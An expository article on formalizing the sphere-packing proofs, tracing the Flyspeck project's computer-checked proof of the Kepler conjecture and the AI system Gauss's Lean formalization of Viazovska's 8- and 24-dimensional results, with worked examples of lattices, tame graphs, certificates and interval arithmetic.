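# From Flyspeck to Gauss: how long it took to formalize the sphere-packing proofs

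## Sphere packing and computer-checked proofs

The sphere-packing problem is to fill as much of space as possible with equal balls that don't overlap. Johannes Kepler guessed the answer for three dimensions in 1611, and Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in eight dimensions in 2016 and, within days, solved it in 24 dimensions with four co-authors. Computers have since checked formal versions of all these proofs step by step. The Flyspeck project finished checking the three-dimensional proof in 2014. People then began a formal version of the eight-dimensional proof. In early 2026, Gauss, an AI system built by the company Math, Inc., finished that version and then wrote one for the 24-dimensional proof.

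### Packings and their densities

Packing coins on a table is the two-dimensional case of sphere packing. In a square grid, the coins cover about 78.5 per cent of the surface. In a honeycomb pattern, where each coin touches six others, they cover about 90.7 per cent, the most any arrangement can cover, as Murtagh explains in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* (2026).

Those figures hold for an endless table. On a real one the edges waste some room, and how much they waste depends on the table. Mathematicians get rid of the edges with a limit. Draw a large ball of radius R around some fixed point, work out what fraction of it the packing fills, and let R grow without end. The value that the fraction approaches is the packing density. For an irregular packing the fraction may never settle down, so Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension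 8*, take the limit superior, which is the highest level the fraction keeps returning to:

density = lim sup (R → ∞) of [volume of the balls inside radius R] ÷ [volume of the ball of radius R]

Solving the sphere-packing problem in a given dimension means finding the largest density that any packing in that dimension can have. Other definitions are possible, but Cohn (2022) notes in *The work of Maryna Viazovska* that nearly all reasonable ones are equivalent.

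In three dimensions, the face-centred cubic packing has the highest possible density. It is the way greengrocers stack oranges, with each layer sitting in the hollows of the layer below. Infinitely many other packings are equally dense, because layers can be shifted into a different set of hollows without changing the density. Kepler's conjecture, in the form Hales proved, is only that no packing is denser than the face-centred cubic.

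Balls in higher dimensions can be defined without picturing them. A point in eight-dimensional space is a list of eight numbers. The distance between two points is given by Pythagoras' formula, with eight squares instead of two, and a ball is everything within a fixed distance of its centre. Packings of these balls are useful to engineers because each one can serve as an error-correcting code for a channel such as radio.

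| Dimension | A densest packing | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | face-centred cubic | π/√18 ≈ 0.74 |
| 8 | E8 lattice | π⁴/384 ≈ 0.254 |
| 24 | Leech lattice | π¹²/12! ≈ 0.0019 |

A lattice is a regular grid of points that looks the same from each of them. The construction of the E8 lattice starts with the points in eight dimensions whose coordinates are whole numbers that add up to an even number, like the black squares of a chessboard. Nearest neighbours, such as the origin and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), are √2 apart. The deepest holes between the points lie at places like (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½), which is √(8 × ¼) = √2 from the origin. If equal balls are centred on the points and touch their nearest neighbours, each of these holes has room for exactly one more ball of the same size. In three dimensions the same construction gives the face-centred cubic packing, but the point (½, ½, ½) is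 only about 0.87 from the origin, so no extra ball fits. Even in eight dimensions, the deep holes can't all be filled, because neighbouring holes are only 1 apart. Filling only the half whose coordinates add up to an even number gives E8.

Its density depends on the radius of the balls and the number of balls per unit of volume. The closest centres are √2 apart, so the balls have radius √2/2. There is one ball per unit of volume, because the whole-number grid has one point per unit, the chessboard rule removes half of them, and filling half of the deep holes doubles the number left. The density is therefore the volume of one ball. An eight-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/24, and (√2/2)⁸ is 1/16, so the density is π⁴/384, or about a quarter. The Leech lattice also has one ball per unit of volume, but its balls have radius 1. Its density is the volume of a unit ball in 24 dimensions,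 which is so small that even the best possible packing there leaves more than 99.8 per cent of space empty.

This arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to prove that no other packing is denser, because the proof must also rule out every irregular packing. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that the face-centred cubic packing is denser than any other lattice packing in three dimensions. But there is no general reason why the densest packing should be a lattice, and in ten dimensions the densest one known is not. As of July 2026, according to *Optimal Extensions of Cross-Sections* (2026), mathematicians had solved the problem only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24. In September, Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues announced a proof for dimension 4 in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (2026).

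### What a proof assistant checks

Referees check proofs by reading them, and they can miss errors. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025) describes arguments that run to scores of pages, in which one wrong minus sign can invalidate the main result. A proof assistant is software that does this checking. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms and results it has already verified. Translating a theorem and its proof into such a language is called formalization. The first proof assistants date from the late 1960s. Flyspeck used two of them, HOL Light and Isabelle, while the formalizations of the eight- and 24-dimensional proofs use a newer one, Lean.

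Here is a complete Lean file entry, adapted from an example of Kontorovich's:

```
theorem sqrt2_irrational : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by
  sorry
```

The author chooses the name that follows the word "theorem". The statement, that the square root of 2 is irrational, comes after the colon. The proof belongs after ":=", but here there is only "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the entry with a warning, and the author can use the theorem elsewhere and prove it later. A development with no sorries left is called "sorry-free", which is what "finished" usually means.

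In place of the sorry, users mostly write tactics, commands that tell Lean to do things like simplify an expression or split a claim into cases. A tactic can be an enormous program, and an AI system may now write the tactics. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI system because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, tactics must produce a full proof in Lean's basic logical language. The kernel, a small part of the software, then checks that proof. If a tactic has a bug or an AI system makes a mistake, the kernel will probably reject the proof. Only an error in the kernel or the logic behind it could let a false theorem through. Since the kernel is small, other people can write their own versions of it. Lean now comes with several, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running a suspicious proof through more than one.

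Lean's editor shows a tick mark beside a proved theorem even if an earlier theorem it relies on still contains a sorry. Users can check for this by having Lean print every axiom the theorem depends on. A sorry in the proof, or in anything it relies on, appears in that list as an extra axiom, whereas an ordinary finished proof depends on at most three standard ones.

The kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement means what the user intended. If someone defined packing density wrongly, so that every packing had density zero, Lean would accept a proof that E8 is optimal, but the theorem would be worthless. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a statement has a valid proof from whether it is the intended statement, and Lean can check only the first. People still have to read the final statement and all the definitions behind it, but they can skip the proof, which is nearly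 always far longer.

### From a page of proof to formal text

The usual textbook proof that √2 is irrational takes a few lines. If √2 were a fraction m/n in lowest terms, then m² = 2n², so m is even, so n is even too, and the fraction wasn't in lowest terms. When Kontorovich had this argument formalized with the help of AI tools, it came to 140 lines. The textbook leaves out details that no reader would want to see, such as why m and n can be chosen so that they are not both even, and why a whole number that isn't twice something must be one more than twice something. In a proof assistant, each of these steps must be justified, and each 2 must be specified as a whole number or a real number.

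But the 140 lines were unnecessary, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contains the theorem as irrational_sqrt_two, and one can cite it in place of the sorry above. A library is a collection of formalized mathematics that later projects can build on. Mathlib has about 2 million lines, written by more than 600 contributors since 2017, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). A proof can be short if the library already contains everything it needs, but if a theory is missing, somebody has to write it first.

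The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the original. A factor of 4 is typical and 10 is not unusual, according to *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026). *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) reports a factor of 5.6 for a recent result in combinatorics and presents it as a sign of difficulty. The union-closed project had a factor below 1, partly because other people had already formalized the background theory and partly because Isabelle's automation was good at finding short proofs.

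Page counts are a poor guide to the work of formalizing a proof. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project aimed at the classification of finite simple groups, compared the page counts of 46 sections of source text with the lines of Lean needed to formalize each, counting both new code and the parts of Mathlib it used. The correlation was only 0.12. One single-page section needed about 5,000 lines, and another needed more than 103,000. We therefore can't judge from the 300 pages of Hales's written proof alone how much harder it was to formalize than Viazovska's.

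A formalization team has three separate jobs: stating the theorem, supplying the background theory that the library lacks, and filling in the steps of the proof.

Stating the theorem formally can take thought. Hariharan and colleagues define a packing in Lean as a set of centres together with a positive distance and a proof that any two centres are at least that far apart. The balls have half that distance as their radius. After defining density, the best density in each dimension and the E8 packing, they can state in one line Viazovska's theorem that the best density in dimension 8 equals the density of the E8 packing. The Flyspeck team kept volume out of its statement, as Hales (2022) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, and counted centres instead. Its theorem is that, for balls of radius 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most πr³/√18 plus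 an error term proportional to r². Dividing by r³ and letting r grow gives the familiar density.

The state of the library matters most for background theory. Viazovska's proof uses modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex number, and integrals along paths in the complex plane. When the Lean project began, Mathlib had many of the definitions the project needed for modular forms but too little about path integrals. The team partly got around this by choosing rectangular paths, for which Mathlib had the key theorem. Mathlib covered other fields less well. As late as September 2025, Kontorovich could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him.

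Filling in the steps is the easiest job for a team to share, and in Lean teams usually do this with a blueprint. A blueprint is a detailed plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, divided into small lemmas, with a link from each lemma to its formal version and a graph of which lemmas depend on which. In the routine that *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes, mathematicians write the plan, Lean experts translate each statement and leave a sorry where its proof should go, and then they fill in the sorries while the graph changes colour to show what is done. A contributor can prove one lemma without understanding the rest. Blueprints are useful to machines too, because they break a huge task into small ones that the kernel can check separately.

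Autoformalization is the formalization of ordinary mathematical text by an AI system. According to *LeanSide* (2026), recent research has mainly dealt with parts of this task, such as translating statements or proving statements that are already formal, while less of it attempts whole proofs. By November 2026, *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, offered mathematicians a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from what Mathlib provides.

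### Eleven years and five days

Flyspeck took more than a decade. It began in 2003, and *Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* gives 10 August 2014 as its official end. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) reports that Gauss completed the eight-dimensional proof in five days and then formalized the 24-dimensional one in two weeks.

The two projects started from different points, though. Hales set out to formalize a proof that its referees were still struggling to check, and he and his collaborators rewrote much of it along the way. Gauss started from a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, which the Sphere Packing Project, the group that ran the effort, says took almost two years of human work. The projects also differed in their theorems, proof methods, libraries and what each team counted as finished. It is therefore unclear how much of the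 gap between eleven years and five days is due to AI.

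## Hales's proof and the Flyspeck project, 1998 to 2014

The proof that Hales and Ferguson announced in August 1998 consisted of about 300 pages of text and three sets of computer calculations. The text reduces a question about infinitely many balls to a finite list of cases, and the calculations deal with them. Hales later rebuilt almost every part of the proof but kept this outline. The steps below follow the rebuilt version, which Flyspeck checked.

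### From infinitely many balls to a list of graphs

The proof begins by cutting space into pieces, so that the packing can be studied near one ball at a time. The obvious pieces to use are Voronoi cells, each of which contains all the points closer to one ball's centre than to any other. In two dimensions, these cells lead to a proof that the honeycomb pattern is the densest. In three dimensions, the Voronoi cells of the face-centred cubic packing are rhombic dodecahedra, solids with twelve diamond-shaped faces, and each ball fills 74.0 per cent of its cell. But Hales explains that a ball can have a smaller cell than that. If twelve neighbours touch it in the right places, its cell is a regular dodecahedron, with twelve pentagonal faces, and the ball fills about 75.5 per cent of it. Regular dodecahedra can't fill space on their own, so a crowded cell like this must have emptier ones nearby.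 A proof has to find a way to offset the crowded cells with the emptier ones.

László Fejes Tóth suggested in 1953 averaging each cell with the cells around it, but as of 2022 nobody had proved that this gives the right bound. Hales began trying other partitions around 1989. The 1998 proof used a hybrid partition, whose complicated cells he called decomposition stars. The rebuilt proof uses a simpler partition that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007.

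The next step is to reduce the problem to one ball and its neighbours. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) describe how to do this with Marchal's cells in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the official account of Flyspeck. They calculate a number for a cell from its volume, angles and edge lengths, then show that the numbers for all the cells around certain shared edges never add up to less than zero. This turns a problem about volumes into one about distances between centres.

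To state the new problem, put a ball of radius 1 at the origin and look at the other balls whose centres are within 2.52 of it. None of those centres can be closer than 2, because the balls don't overlap. Give each neighbour a weight that falls steadily from 1 at distance 2 to 0 at distance 2.52:

weight = (2.52 − distance) ÷ 0.52

Kepler's conjecture follows if the weights never add up to more than 12. In the face-centred cubic packing, each ball touches twelve others, and the next-nearest centres, 2√2 ≈ 2.83 away, are too far to add any weight, so the total is exactly 12. An arrangement with twelve touching balls and a thirteenth slightly further out would bring the total above 12. The proof only needs to consider arrangements with at most 15 neighbours.

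An arrangement that broke the rule would define a graph, with a node for each neighbouring ball and an edge between neighbours that are close together. Seen from the central ball, the graph looks like a map on a globe, with edges that never cross. Hales proved that any such graph must satisfy a long list of conditions, for example that every face has between three and six sides. He called a graph that satisfies all of them "tame". The most important property behind these conditions, the "main estimate", is also the most technically difficult part of the text.

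A tame graph is only a possible counterexample, because it may not correspond to any real arrangement of balls. A computer search lists all the tame graphs, 18,762 in the final version of the proof. For each one, the computer generates constraints on the distances and angles that the balls would have to satisfy, then tries to show that they contradict each other.

The exact constraints are hard to handle because the angles depend on the distances in a complicated way. The computer therefore replaces them with looser constraints that are linear, meaning that they contain no powers or products of the unknowns. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. To show that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 can't both be true, they write y for x² and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y must be at most 3 but also at least 6, which is impossible. If the looser constraints contradict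 each other, the original ones do too. For about half of the tame graphs, this doesn't work at first, and the computer has to split the problem into smaller cases. Once it has ruled out every graph, no counterexample is left.

The proof also relies throughout on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities. Each one means that a complicated function stays negative over a range of distances. Most are about small groups of balls. The centres of four balls form a tetrahedron with six edges, so an inequality may involve six unknown lengths at once. Hales and Ferguson also proved these inequalities by computer.

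### Why the referees gave up

Hales hoped for quick publication because the conjecture had a history of false claims. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to parts of Hsiang's argument in 1994. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the new proof to a panel of twelve referees. The proof came with 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code, data and results, according to the blog post *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014).

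*A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) shows what the referees faced. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines of code in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages, and Ferguson had separately written 137,000 lines of C. A simplified proof of the four-colour theorem, another famous computer-assisted result, needed fewer than 3,000 lines. Because the computers of the mid-1990s could barely complete the calculations, Hales and Ferguson had optimized the code heavily, often without comments explaining what they had done. The written proof cites calculations by labels such as CALC-821707685, but a search for that label on the proof's website would have found nothing.

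Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The referees tested many individual claims and found them essentially correct, but they only glanced at the program of more than 2,000 lines that listed the tame graphs. In the end, they were 99 per cent certain that the proof was right but could not certify it. Hales writes that they became exhausted and quit.

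The *Annals* published an abridged version in November 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. The editors of the *Annals* also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs. They would examine what the authors had done to avoid errors, but would not necessarily check the computer part line by line.

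By then Hales had started looking for another way to settle whether the proof was correct. He announced Flyspeck in January 2003, at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Baltimore. He has since written that he was frustrated and wanted to bypass the referees, but that he also expected formalization to become central to mathematics. Hales (2006) points out in *Introduction to the Flyspeck Project* that the proof relies on relatively few results from elsewhere. That made it a reasonable candidate in one respect, because there was less background to formalize. According to the project's page, the name came from searching an English dictionary for words containing f, p and k in that order, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler".

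### The first five years

The team began with the calculations because it wasn't clear whether a proof assistant could reproduce them. Three doctoral students each took one of the three main pieces of code.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow worked on the tame graphs in Munich. They rewrote Hales's Java program inside Isabelle and proved that it could not miss a tame graph. The proof, which took more than 17,000 lines, confirmed that Hales's list was complete. Some of the list's 5,128 entries were duplicates or weren't tame, and the new list had only 2,771. This was Flyspeck's first major success, and Hales says it was crucial in getting people interested in the project.

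In the other two theses, Steven Obua and Roland Zumkeller didn't finish their parts. Obua used Isabelle to rule out 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs. Zumkeller used a third proof assistant, Coq, to develop a method for the nonlinear inequalities. Alexey Solovyev later completed both jobs in HOL Light. In 2004, the team also decided to reimplement the original programs, and by 2008 Sean McLaughlin had rewritten most of them in a single language, Standard ML.

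Hales spent much of this time rewriting the text to spell out every argument in full. The decomposition stars were so complicated that the text at one point grew to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000.

Marchal's partition solved this problem in 2007. At first Marchal seemed to be claiming a new proof of the conjecture, but his calculations were incomplete and he withdrew the claim. Hales adapted his own proof to Marchal's cells, which made the text much shorter but gave the computer more cases to check and longer calculations to do. This suited Flyspeck, since a computer can work through extra cases overnight, while each extra page of text would have meant more work for people.

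But it also meant changing parts that were already finished. The definition of a tame graph changed with the partition, so Nipkow's group in Munich had to revise its work. The search now had to go through about 2 billion graphs instead of 20 million, and the group had to optimize it so that it wouldn't run out of time and memory. The final list was almost seven times as long as the one from the first formalization.

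Hales had made another large change in 2005, when he replaced planar graphs with hypermaps. A graph is planar if one can draw it on a flat surface without edges crossing. This is easy to see in a picture but awkward to prove formally. Georges Gonthier had avoided the problem in his formalization of the four-colour theorem by using hypermaps, which don't need a picture.

In a hypermap, each edge of the graph becomes two "darts", one at each end. Three permutations, or rules for moving from one dart to another, record which darts share an edge, a node or a face. A triangle, for example, has six darts. The edge rule groups them into three pairs, and the node rule groups them into three different pairs. The face rule groups them into two sets of three, one for the inside of the triangle and one for the outside. Euler's formula says that a connected planar graph satisfies

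nodes − edges + faces = 2

and here 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. The Flyspeck team used this formula to define what it means for a hypermap to be planar, so checking planarity became a matter of counting.

Some of the early work turned out to be unnecessary. The team formalized the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop in the plane separates an inside from an outside. This sounds obvious but is hard to prove for very irregular loops. The final proof needed the theorem only for polygons drawn on a sphere.

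### From Hanoi to the finished proof

Jason Rute at Carnegie Mellon University and a group of mathematicians in Hanoi began major work on formalizing the written proof in 2008, with money from the US National Science Foundation. A 2009 conference at Hanoi's Institute of Mathematics turned Flyspeck into a large international collaboration, with its main centres in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi. The project lasted more than eleven years, but the main effort to formalize the written proof took about six.

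In a 2010 progress report, Hales and colleagues estimated that the whole project was about half finished. The formalization of the text was still at an early stage.

Once the plan was in place, the work was easy to share because Hales had made the chapters as independent as he could and broken long proofs into short lemmas. A formal proof of any lemma was useful no matter who wrote it or in what style. The Hanoi group even had its own tactics with Vietnamese names, including a popular one called *nhanh* ("fast"). This freedom also left the project with three list libraries, which had come from three different proof assistants and differed in subtle ways, and somebody had to reconcile them.

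Hales published the rebuilt proof in 2012 as a book, *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*. The team had revised it whenever the formalization exposed a problem, but it still wasn't detailed enough in places. It skips the proof of the inequality that links Marchal's cells to the problem about neighbouring balls, and says only that this is a delicate computer calculation. The team wrote an unpublished 84-page appendix with the details of that calculation and of how to formalize the main estimate.

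The team gave each lemma a random seven-letter code to help keep the book and the formal proof consistent. For instance, OUIJTWY labels a simple fact about the angles of a right triangle in both. The codes stayed the same when lemmas were renumbered or moved, but keeping the two versions aligned still took considerable effort.

The last large calculation, the check of the nonlinear inequalities, ran in July and August 2014. On 10 August, Hales, Solovyev and Hoang Le Truong, who had led the work on the text, announced on the team's behalf that Flyspeck was complete.

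Looking back, Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original faithfully, and revisionists, who try to improve it. He counts himself a revisionist. Every week he asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing proof would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that revising would.

Hales gives two reasons for this. He is a mathematician, so he naturally paid more attention to the mathematics. He was also working with a new proof that had never had a proper review, whereas many other projects formalize proofs that mathematicians have already polished. Simplifying the proof also had a practical benefit, because every new concept in a formal proof needs its own supporting lemmas, and removing the concept means those lemmas don't have to be formalized. The remark is about Hales's own part in the project,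 and the Hanoi group spent its time differently. Still, a good part of Flyspeck was mathematical research, so the eleven years include more than the time needed to translate a finished proof.

### Libraries and the search for lemmas

The Flyspeck team also had to build much of the background theory they needed. HOL Light already had a good theory of real analysis, which was one reason Hales chose it. John Harrison, who created HOL Light and worked at Intel, added libraries for multivariable calculus, convex sets, polyhedra and volume. Flyspeck needed only three dimensions, but Harrison proved most of the results for any number of dimensions so that other people could use them.

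The rebuilt proof needs the volumes of only a few basic shapes, such as a ball, a tetrahedron and a cone. Yet the 2010 progress report lists calculating specific volumes as the main thing still missing from the library. Harrison had already defined volume and proved its general properties, for example that the volumes of two separate regions add up, but he still needed better theorems for evaluating integrals in several variables.

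Harrison also wrote tools that automated some routine reasoning. When a mathematician writes "without loss of generality, let the point lie on the x-axis", the reader understands that rotating the whole picture changes nothing important. A proof assistant requires a proof of this. One of his tools supplied it automatically, using a database of properties that don't change when one moves, rotates or rescales the picture.

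Another tool proved inequalities by writing them in terms of squares. Suppose that the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution x, and that we want to show that b² is at least 4ac. The tool finds the identity

b² − 4ac = (2ax + b)² − 4a(ax² + bx + c)

The last bracket is zero because x is a solution, and the square can't be negative, so b² − 4ac can't be negative either. An outside program finds the identity, which is the hard part. HOL Light then checks it using only simple algebra, so the proof doesn't depend on the outside program being correct. The tool could prove some of Flyspeck's simpler inequalities this way, but not the difficult ones.

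Most of the other contributors wanted to prove the Kepler conjecture, not build a general library, so they usually proved each lemma only for the case they needed. This saved time during the project but made the results less useful to others. After Flyspeck was finished, Harrison changed how his library defined limits, and somebody had to update the Flyspeck proofs to match.

Even when a lemma existed, people had to find it. HOL Light users normally have to cite a theorem by its exact name, and nobody can remember thousands of names. Harrison and Zumkeller wrote a tool that could search for part of a name or for a pattern in the theorem itself. A user could search, for example, for every theorem that gives a formula for π. Hales says that searching took up much of the time spent writing formal proofs, and he recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. At a minute each, these would have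 taken him about four working weeks, not counting the time he spent deciding what to look for or trying out lemmas that didn't fit.

### Twenty work-years

The finished proof scripts have about half a million lines. According to the official account, this may have been a record for a verification project at the time. The kernel checks many more small steps than there are lines. On the HOL users' mailing list, a member who signed as Mark put the number of steps in the billions.

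Hales estimates that the project took 20 work-years, the same number as in his forecasts. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof* (2006) reports his forecast of 20 work-years and explains that ten people could do that much work in two years. In their 2010 progress report, Hales and colleagues again predicted "about twenty work-years". People have sometimes misread this as calendar time. The 2014 blog post, for example, says that he expected Flyspeck to take 20 years, which would mean that it finished well ahead of schedule.

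The forecast was about right if the final figure is accurate. But Hales gives no breakdown of that figure, and it is suspiciously close to the original estimate, so I would treat it as a rough guess rather than a count of hours.

Flyspeck took 20 work-years of labour over the eleven years and seven months from January 2003 to August 2014, the equivalent of fewer than two people working full-time. More than twenty people contributed, but most could give it only part of their time, which is partly why the project took so long.

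### The errors, and the proof that Flyspeck verified

The team corrected hundreds of small errors, which is normal for a formalization. One was a bug in the Java program that listed the tame graphs. The faulty part of the code never ran in the original proof, so that proof's list was correct, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the blueprint.

The most significant error was in the main estimate. Part of the argument divides the surroundings of the central ball into regions, like countries on a globe, and requires each region's boundary to be a simple polygon. This can fail if, for example, a triangle of balls lies inside a larger region with no edge connecting it to the boundary. To fix this, Hales slid the triangle, without changing its shape, until it was close enough to another ball to form a new edge. He overlooked that a different ball, hidden behind an existing edge,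 might get in the way first.

Hales and colleagues showed in 2010 that this can't happen. In one case, two balls touch, so their centres are 2 apart, and two separate edges pass through the triangle formed by those centres and the centre of the central ball. Each edge is at most 3.2 long, and its ends are at least 2 from every corner of the triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the edge stays at least √(2² − 1.6²) = 1.2 from each corner. This leaves a space less than 1.044 across for both edges to pass through, and Hales and colleagues then prove that the edges can't come that close together. The full repair takes about 13 pages.

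The claim in the original proof was therefore true, but the argument for it was incomplete. Writing the proof out in more detail for the blueprint exposed the gap, without help from a proof assistant. The formalization of the text had barely begun at that point.

Flyspeck verified the blueprint, not the 1998 proof. The blueprint uses a different partition of space, different definitions and a completely different collection of nonlinear inequalities. Hales and colleagues say explicitly that they can't claim the original text or its computer code is free of errors. One correct proof is enough to establish Kepler's conjecture, but the referees had been unable to determine whether the 1998 proof was correct in every detail, and that question never got a formal answer.

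The theorem itself, a bound on the number of centres near the origin, is short. HOL Light represents a packing by the set V of its centres, and requires that any two points of V less than 2 apart are the same point. In full, the theorem says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

The error term cr² accounts for effects at the edge of the container, whose surface grows like r² while its volume grows like r³. The condition r ≥ 1 excludes tiny containers, which could hold one centre even though the right-hand side is almost zero. In the formalized statement, c may depend on the packing. A single value would work for all packings, and an informal calculation gives 24,373 as one possible value, but the team formalized only this weaker version because it is enough for Kepler's conjecture.

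The team proved this theorem in HOL Light, assuming that the nonlinear inequalities hold and that the list of tame graphs is complete. They proved the inequalities in separate HOL Light sessions and the completeness of the list in Isabelle.

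## Checking Flyspeck's calculations

Most of Flyspeck's half a million lines formalize the written part of Hales's proof, but the three calculations took nearly all the computing time. For the tame graphs, the team proved a program correct and then ran it. For the other two calculations, they used unverified programs to search for the answers and HOL Light to check each one.

### Listing the tame graphs

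The program that Bauer and Nipkow verified in Isabelle builds graphs one face at a time. It starts from a polygon that has a finished outer face and an unfinished inner one. At each step it draws a new loop in an unfinished face, which leaves one finished face and perhaps some smaller unfinished ones. It tries every possible way of doing this, and a graph is complete when it has no unfinished faces left.

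To save time, the program abandons a drawing once it can no longer become a tame graph. Each rule for doing this needs a proof that it never discards a tame graph, and the most effective rules are the hardest to prove safe. Hales and colleagues therefore used simpler rules than the original Java program did. Some graphs that aren't tame still get through, but they are harmless because they only give the next calculation more candidates to rule out.

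Once Bauer and Nipkow had proved that the program can't miss a tame graph, Isabelle ran it and confirmed that every graph it produced was on the list. For this run, Isabelle translated the program into ML, an ordinary programming language, and accepted the outcome as a theorem. This let it process 2 billion graphs in a few hours. But anyone who relies on the result must trust the translation and the software that ran the ML code, as well as Isabelle's kernel.

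HOL Light's kernel doesn't allow this shortcut. Later experiments by Solovyev, reported by Hales, suggest that HOL Light would need about 3,000 hours to check the list one logical step at a time.

Hales also regrets the choice of algorithm. He designed it around 1993, without formalization in mind, and it went from Java to ML to Isabelle before he had to prove things about it in HOL Light. It stores the same information about a graph in several places, so he needed a series of lemmas just to show that the copies always match.

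### Certificates for the linear programs

For each tame graph, the computer has to show that a set of linear constraints on distances and angles can't all hold. Such a set is called a linear program. Hales and colleagues give a small example with two unknowns:

x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0

The first step is to replace the irrational numbers with decimals that make the constraints slightly looser:

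x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6

Now multiply the first of these by 0.704 and add the second:

1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176

But since x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, the left-hand side is at least 8.52, so the constraints contradict each other.

Finding the multiplier 0.704 takes some work, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. A list of multipliers that can be checked this way is called a certificate. An ordinary program called GLPK found approximate multipliers for Flyspeck, and a second program adjusted them until the arithmetic worked out exactly. HOL Light then did the sums with whole numbers. If either program had made a mistake, the sums wouldn't have produced a contradiction, and HOL Light would have rejected the certificate.

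After splitting the difficult cases, the team had 43,078 linear programs, which HOL Light could check in about 15 hours on one computer. The team also had to prove that each constraint holds for any counterexample with the given graph. They automated much of this but proved some of the constraints by hand.

### Proving an inequality for every point in a box

The team knew from the start that the nonlinear inequalities would be the hardest calculation to check. One of them, which Solovyev and Hales (2013), in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, use as a test, is about a tetrahedron whose six edges are all between 2 and 2.52 long. Let a be the length of one edge, d the length of the opposite edge and s the total length of the other four. The inequality gives a lower bound for the angle, in radians, between the two faces that meet along a:

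angle > 1.629 + 0.763(d − 2.52) + 0.315(a − 2) − 0.414(s − 8)

The right-hand side is linear, so this bound can be used in a linear program with the angle as a separate unknown. The bound is very tight. If d is 2.52 and the other edges are all 2, the angle is about 1.6292, so the inequality holds by only 0.0002.

Testing millions of tetrahedra on a computer wouldn't prove the rule, even if none broke it, because the six edge lengths can take infinitely many values. The allowed combinations form a six-dimensional box, and the proof has to cover every point in it.

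Interval arithmetic does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a computer can't store π exactly, but it can store the interval [3.14, 3.15], which contains π. Subtracting one interval from another gives a new interval that runs from the smallest possible result to the largest.

Hales and colleagues illustrate the method and its main weakness with the function x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. Over this range, arctan x lies between about 0.78 and 1.11, so the method gives a lower bound of 1 − 1.11 = −0.11 and an upper bound of 2 − 0.78 = 1.22. The function is positive throughout, but these bounds don't prove it because they allow negative values. The interval is too wide because the method treats the two x's as unrelated. To reach −0.11, x would have to be 1 in the first term and 2 in the second.

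A Taylor approximation gives a better interval. It starts from the value at the midpoint and limits how far the function can move away from it. If m is the midpoint of the range, w is the distance from m to either end, and K is the largest size of the second derivative anywhere in the range, then for every x in the range

|g(x) − g(m)| ≤ |g′(m)|·w + ½·K·w²

Here m is 1.5 and w is 0.5. The value at the midpoint is between 0.517 and 0.518, the slope there is at most 0.693, and the second derivative is never larger than 0.5 in size. The function can therefore move at most

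0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.409

from its midpoint value. This puts it in the interval [0.108, 0.927], which proves that it is positive. The true range is about 0.215 to 0.893. With six variables, the formula has a slope for each variable and a second derivative for each pair.

If the Taylor interval is still too wide, the computer cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries each half separately. Even plain interval arithmetic can show that x − arctan x is positive after one cut, since its lower bound on [1, 1.5] is 1 − 0.983 = 0.017. But in six dimensions the number of boxes grows quickly. Halving every side once gives 64 boxes, and doing so again gives 4,096. Taylor intervals help mainly because they usually need fewer cuts.

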